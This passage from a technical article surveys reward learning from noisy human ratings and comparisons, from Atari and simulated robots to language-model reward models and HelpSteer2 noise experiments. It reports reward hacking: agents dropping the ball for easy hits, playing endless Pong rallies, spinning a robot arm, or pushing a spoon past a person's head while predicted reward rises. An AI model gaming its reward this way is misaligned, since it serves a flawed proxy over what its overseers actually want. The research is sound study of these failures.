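3. Each score applies to the actions of the previous 0.2 to 4 seconds, because trainers react with a delay. The small network minimises the squared error between predictions and scores, and it trains on old scores repeatedly.
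4. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted score.

This method assumes that the trainer has already taken an action's consequences into account, so unlike score regression, it does not add up rewards over time.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. By the end, six of the nine agents outscored their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same pixels, but Warnell and colleagues changed the model, the loss and the reuse of scores at once, so we can't tell how much the compression contributed.

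An autoencoder keeps whatever helps to rebuild the picture, so compression may also lose a small ball that matters greatly to the trainer but takes up only a few pixels. The 100 numbers evidently contained enough information for Bowling, the only game in the study.

### Atari rewards from human comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model directly on Atari screens, without a separate compression step. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, called the two equal or declined to compare them. They answered about 5,500 questions per game, which took roughly five hours.

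The researchers assumed that contractors answer at random 10% of the time. If the reward model gives the chosen clip a probability of P, the training loss uses 0.9P + 0.05 instead. A random answer is right half the time, so this is the same as assuming that 5% of labels are flipped. The loss for a single label cannot exceed −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, which limits the influence of mistaken labels. The scripted teacher in the original experiments made no mistakes, although Metz and colleagues describe the 10% as labels flipped in simulation.

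On most of the seven games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse. They often matched the results of 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have done worse because of mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of labelling that concentrated the labels on a few kinds of situation. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips can be hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than scripted ones because people gave credit for progress towards overtaking a car. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

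They also compared learning from scores with learning from comparisons, using a scripted teacher that made no errors in either. Each score was a segment's total reward. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied widely in size. Neither was consistently better on Atari, where the researchers had limited the size of the rewards. Scores can therefore be harder to learn from even when they contain no noise.

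Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that contractors were wrong between 5% and 10% of the time. In simulations, similar error rates had little effect on most of nine games but did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and few comparisons are informative.

Besides random slips, the contractors' labels contained systematic errors that more labels of the same kind would not have corrected. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

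Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their predicted reward kept rising while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued. In the original runs, the annotator saw such behaviour soon after it appeared and labelled it as bad. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they collected labels only at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies.

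### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied these failures systematically. The inputs were lists of measurements from simulated robots instead of images, which made it possible to see which measurements the reward model relied on. The tasks for the robot arm included reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

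They started with a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 trajectories of varying quality for each task. A scripted teacher compared every pair without error, giving 52,326 labels. They tested the reward model on pairs from 60 other trajectories, then used it to train an agent.

| Task | Correct on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
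|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing agent than for the agent trained on the true reward (45 versus 3 for reaching), so poor training of the agents cannot explain these results.

In the feeding task, for example, most recorded trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. As in the earlier speed example, the reward model learned to favour movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth. Moving in that direction brings the spoon closer only until it reaches the mouth, but the agent kept going and moved the spoon behind the person's head. The new pairs could not reveal the mistake because they came from the same kind of trajectory as the training pairs.

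In the reaching task, eight of the 13 inputs had no influence on the true reward, including the speed at which the joints turned. Fast turning was slightly more common in good trajectories, so the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs the researchers removed. Removing the misleading input did not help in the feeding task, where that input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such failures to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

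Leaving inputs out of the reward model also hurt performance. When the feeding reward model received no information about the food, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent with the same limited inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

Tien and colleagues then added four kinds of imperfection to the labels, using the Stoc, Mistake, Myopic and Skip teachers from B-Pref. Behaviour became much worse, while accuracy on new pairs stayed high. The Stoc teacher, which follows the Bradley–Terry model, mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and reward models trained on its labels were at least as accurate as those trained on perfect labels. More labels from this teacher seemed to make performance worse.

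To see why, they measured the distance between the learned and true rewards for feeding on two sets of states. On states in the recorded data, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On states that agents visited during training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). The differences are small and averaged over three runs, but they fit the pattern of damage appearing outside the recorded data.

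Low accuracy can also be misleading. In Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues' reward model fitted its labels badly, with a loss more than four times the lowest possible value, yet the agent played well. The model missed many one-point differences between similar clips but detected important events such as crashes.

### Training reward models on graded judgements of text

For a chatbot, the trajectory is an answer to a prompt. The simplest way to use ratings is score regression with a language model in place of the linear formula. The model takes the prompt and answer as input and predicts the human rating as a single number.

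Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the effect of errors as a split of the expected loss. If ρ(x) is the probability that the rating of answer x is wrong, then

$$\text{expected loss}=(1-\rho(x))\times\text{loss against the true rating}+\rho(x)\times\text{average loss against wrong ratings}.$$

A reward model trained with squared error does best by predicting the average rating. Suppose an answer deserves a 4, but 30% of raters overlook its main point and give it a 1, so the model learns 3.1. An easier answer that deserves a 3.5 and always gets it will rank higher, however many ratings are collected. If the error rate and the size of the errors were the same for all answers, the order would be preserved.

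Many datasets instead record how much better one answer is than another. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human judgements, has seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier methods chose by hand how much each level should count. Llama 2's developers, for example, tried requiring a larger gap in reward for "significantly better" than for "slightly better".

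Their own model learns the boundaries between levels from the data. Let s be the difference in reward between the two answers, and let $\zeta_{-3}<\zeta_{-2}<\zeta_{-1}<\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$ be six thresholds. The probability that s, plus some random noise, falls below a threshold is

$$P(\text{below }\zeta_k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\zeta_k-s)}},$$

and the probability of a level is the difference between the values at its two boundaries. Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the first answer's reward is higher by 2. The model then gives a 35% chance to level 2, 27% to level 3, 20% to level 1, 11% to a tie and 8% to a judgement in favour of the second answer. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the recorded levels as probable as possible. If the thresholds are symmetric around zero, as here, swapping the two answers simply reverses the sign of the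 level.

The usual benchmark for such models is RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the share of prompts for which the reward model ranks the better answer higher, so guessing gives 0.5. With Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, the symmetric threshold model scored 0.843, compared with 0.802 for the best of three hand-tuned methods. However, it beat the best hand-tuned method in only three of the six combinations of language model and dataset.

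Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the gap in reward was 87% smaller on average than with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scale of a reward model is arbitrary and their method includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds, and therefore the rewards, small. A fair comparison would first put both models on the same scale.

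### Two kinds of noise in HelpSteer2

Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels in two ways and retrained the symmetric model each time. A shift moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. A replacement swaps the label for one of the seven levels, drawn at random. The table gives the average RewardBench score.

| Share of labels corrupted | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random |
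|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Shifting labels does almost no harm, even when it affects every label. It is also a very mild error, because it can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. The shifts go up and down equally often, so they largely cancel out. The experiment therefore does not show how the model would handle a real bias, although the paper calls the shifts systematic noise and presents them as a model of annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. Thresholds could correct for a habit of exaggerating every preference, but symmetric thresholds could not correct for a habit of favouring whichever answer comes first.

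Random replacement is harsher, but a random level still has the correct direction three times in seven. When half the labels are random, about 21% of clear preferences are reversed and another 7% become ties. A large majority of the labels on similar pairs still have the correct direction, and the model scores 0.757. When all the labels are random, they contain no information about preferences, and the score is close to chance.

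Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since there is only one result per condition. The score with every label shifted is 0.038 higher than with three quarters shifted, which cannot be a real benefit of noise. The drop on RewardBench from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random labels is about as large. Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at that noise level as matching the clean baseline, which is true on a second benchmark (0.655 against 0.654) but uncertain on RewardBench.

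The damage also depends on the subject of the prompt. Replacing half the labels lowered accuracy only from 0.897 to 0.878 on safety prompts, but from 0.804 to 0.619 on reasoning prompts.

### Finer labels and the wisdom of crowds

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, explain why graded labels can help. They treat the share of the population that prefers the first of two answers as the quantity to learn, and assume that labels equal this share on average. If the share is 80%, yes-or-no labels are 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. If raters can also answer "about the same", recorded as 0.5, labels of 1 and 0.5 in a ratio of three to two have the same average but a variance of 0.06. A scale that includes 0.8 could reduce the variance to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, graded labels reduce a standard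 measure of how easily a model overfits.

In their experiments, a language model with a billion parameters scored 76.7% on RewardBench with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the scores differed by less than half a percentage point. However, a larger reward model, not a crowd, supplied the preference shares. The researchers drew the labels from these shares at random, so the assumption held by construction.

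Human raters may not satisfy the assumption that scores are unbiased. To give unbiased graded labels, a rater has to use "slightly better" in the right proportion of cases. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that it means 75% of people would prefer the answer, but few raters could estimate that. They illustrate the assumption with Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The average was accurate because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. If everyone had overestimated the weight of heavy animals, adding more guesses would not have corrected the error.

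### How noisy the labels are

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained model finds implausible.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39% |
| SHP | People | 48% |

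The flags are unconfirmed, since nobody judged the answers again. HH-RLHF and SHP also record comparisons instead of ratings. If the analysis counted every preferred answer as good and every rejected one as bad, as the number of HH-RLHF samples suggests, many flagged answers may be good ones that lost to better ones. Having few flags doesn't prove that a dataset's labels are good either. If all the labels share a bias, a model trained on them will rate the biased labels as plausible. Labels from language models could have this problem, since the vision-language teachers in the robot tests also made systematic mistakes.

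Pan and colleagues' remedy, SelectiveRM, has a similar limitation. It compares each rating with the reward model's predictions for that answer and for others with a similar meaning, then excludes a set share of the ratings, those that conflict most, from training. It did better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. But if raters overrate all long answers, their ratings agree with one another and the method keeps them. Its theoretical guarantee also covers only the answers it keeps.

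People can label the same item differently without making an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the reasons for such disagreement and notes that, for subjects such as hate speech, people often disagree because they interpret the item differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that suits one user but is too wordy for another. Averaging their labels rewards medium length, which may suit neither.

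### What averages out and what does not

Reward models for text tolerate random labeling errors for several reasons. They start from a language model that already represents similar answers in similar ways, so a correct label for one answer helps outweigh a wrong label for a similar one. Im and Li's theorem about clusters depends on the same property. The models are also usually trained on thousands of labels; the HelpSteer2 training set has 8,677. If several people rate each answer, combining their ratings removes much of the remaining noise, as it did in Broukhim and colleagues' study.

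The pretrained representation plausibly helped, but this is not established because none of these noise tests included a model without one. For Atari, Ibarz and colleagues tried a network pretrained on photographs and found only a slight benefit, perhaps because photographs have too little in common with game screens.

None of this helps with errors that raters share, such as overrating long answers. More labels only make the reward model learn the bias more precisely. The textbook recommends comparing answers of equal length during evaluation and auditing labels for drift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift many raters in the same direction. For example, if a long session makes everyone impatient, their errors will not be independent even though they work separately.

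*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports the most extreme mismatch. Human preferences between recordings of a simulated robot hand contradicted the task's true reward in 55% and 60% of cases. The paper treats this as noise. But guessing would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time, so if the 60% is more than a chance result, people were judging by something other than the simulator's reward.

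### Benchmark accuracy and hard optimisation

A benchmark counts each wrongly ranked pair once. Training a language model on the reward treats mistakes very differently. As Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, set out, if the usual penalty for moving away from the original model has weight λ, the best policy π multiplies the original probability $\pi_0$ of each answer y by an exponential in its reward:

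$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely answers to a prompt. The reward model ranks 999 of them correctly, with rewards very close to 0, but gives the worst answer a reward of 10. It still orders 99.8% of all pairs correctly. With λ = 1, the error multiplies the worst answer's weight by about 22,000, and the trained model gives that answer about 96% of the time.

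Limiting the reward reduces this danger. If no reward can exceed 3, the worst answer's share is only 2%. Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and B, the new policy's distance from the original is at most of order B/λ. In their language model experiments, pushing too hard for reward led to high rewards but worse text, and limiting the reward made this less severe.

A limit can also prevent useful changes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Training on these values with λ = 1 raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. Wang and colleagues prove that, within a given limit, it is best to give the full reward B to every answer above a certain value and 0 to every answer below it. In their tests,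 GPT-4 judged the resulting text at least as good as that of rival methods in more than 66% of cases on average. The proof assumes that the user's values are known correctly, so it offers no protection against a reward model that has learned to overvalue length.

Penalising distance from the data can also fail. When Tien and colleagues added such a penalty to their robot tasks, the agents learned to exploit it too, and performance got worse.

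Neither Afsharrad and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained a language model with their noisy reward models, so we don't know whether the reward models that scored 0.829 and 0.843 would lead to equally good answers. Aouad and colleagues optimised rewards learned from noisy labels, but a scripted teacher supplied the labels. A more informative test would train a reward model on the corrupted HelpSteer2 labels, optimise a language model heavily against it and ask people to judge the answers. Those judgements could also be added to the training data, as in Ibarz and colleagues' successful Atari runs.
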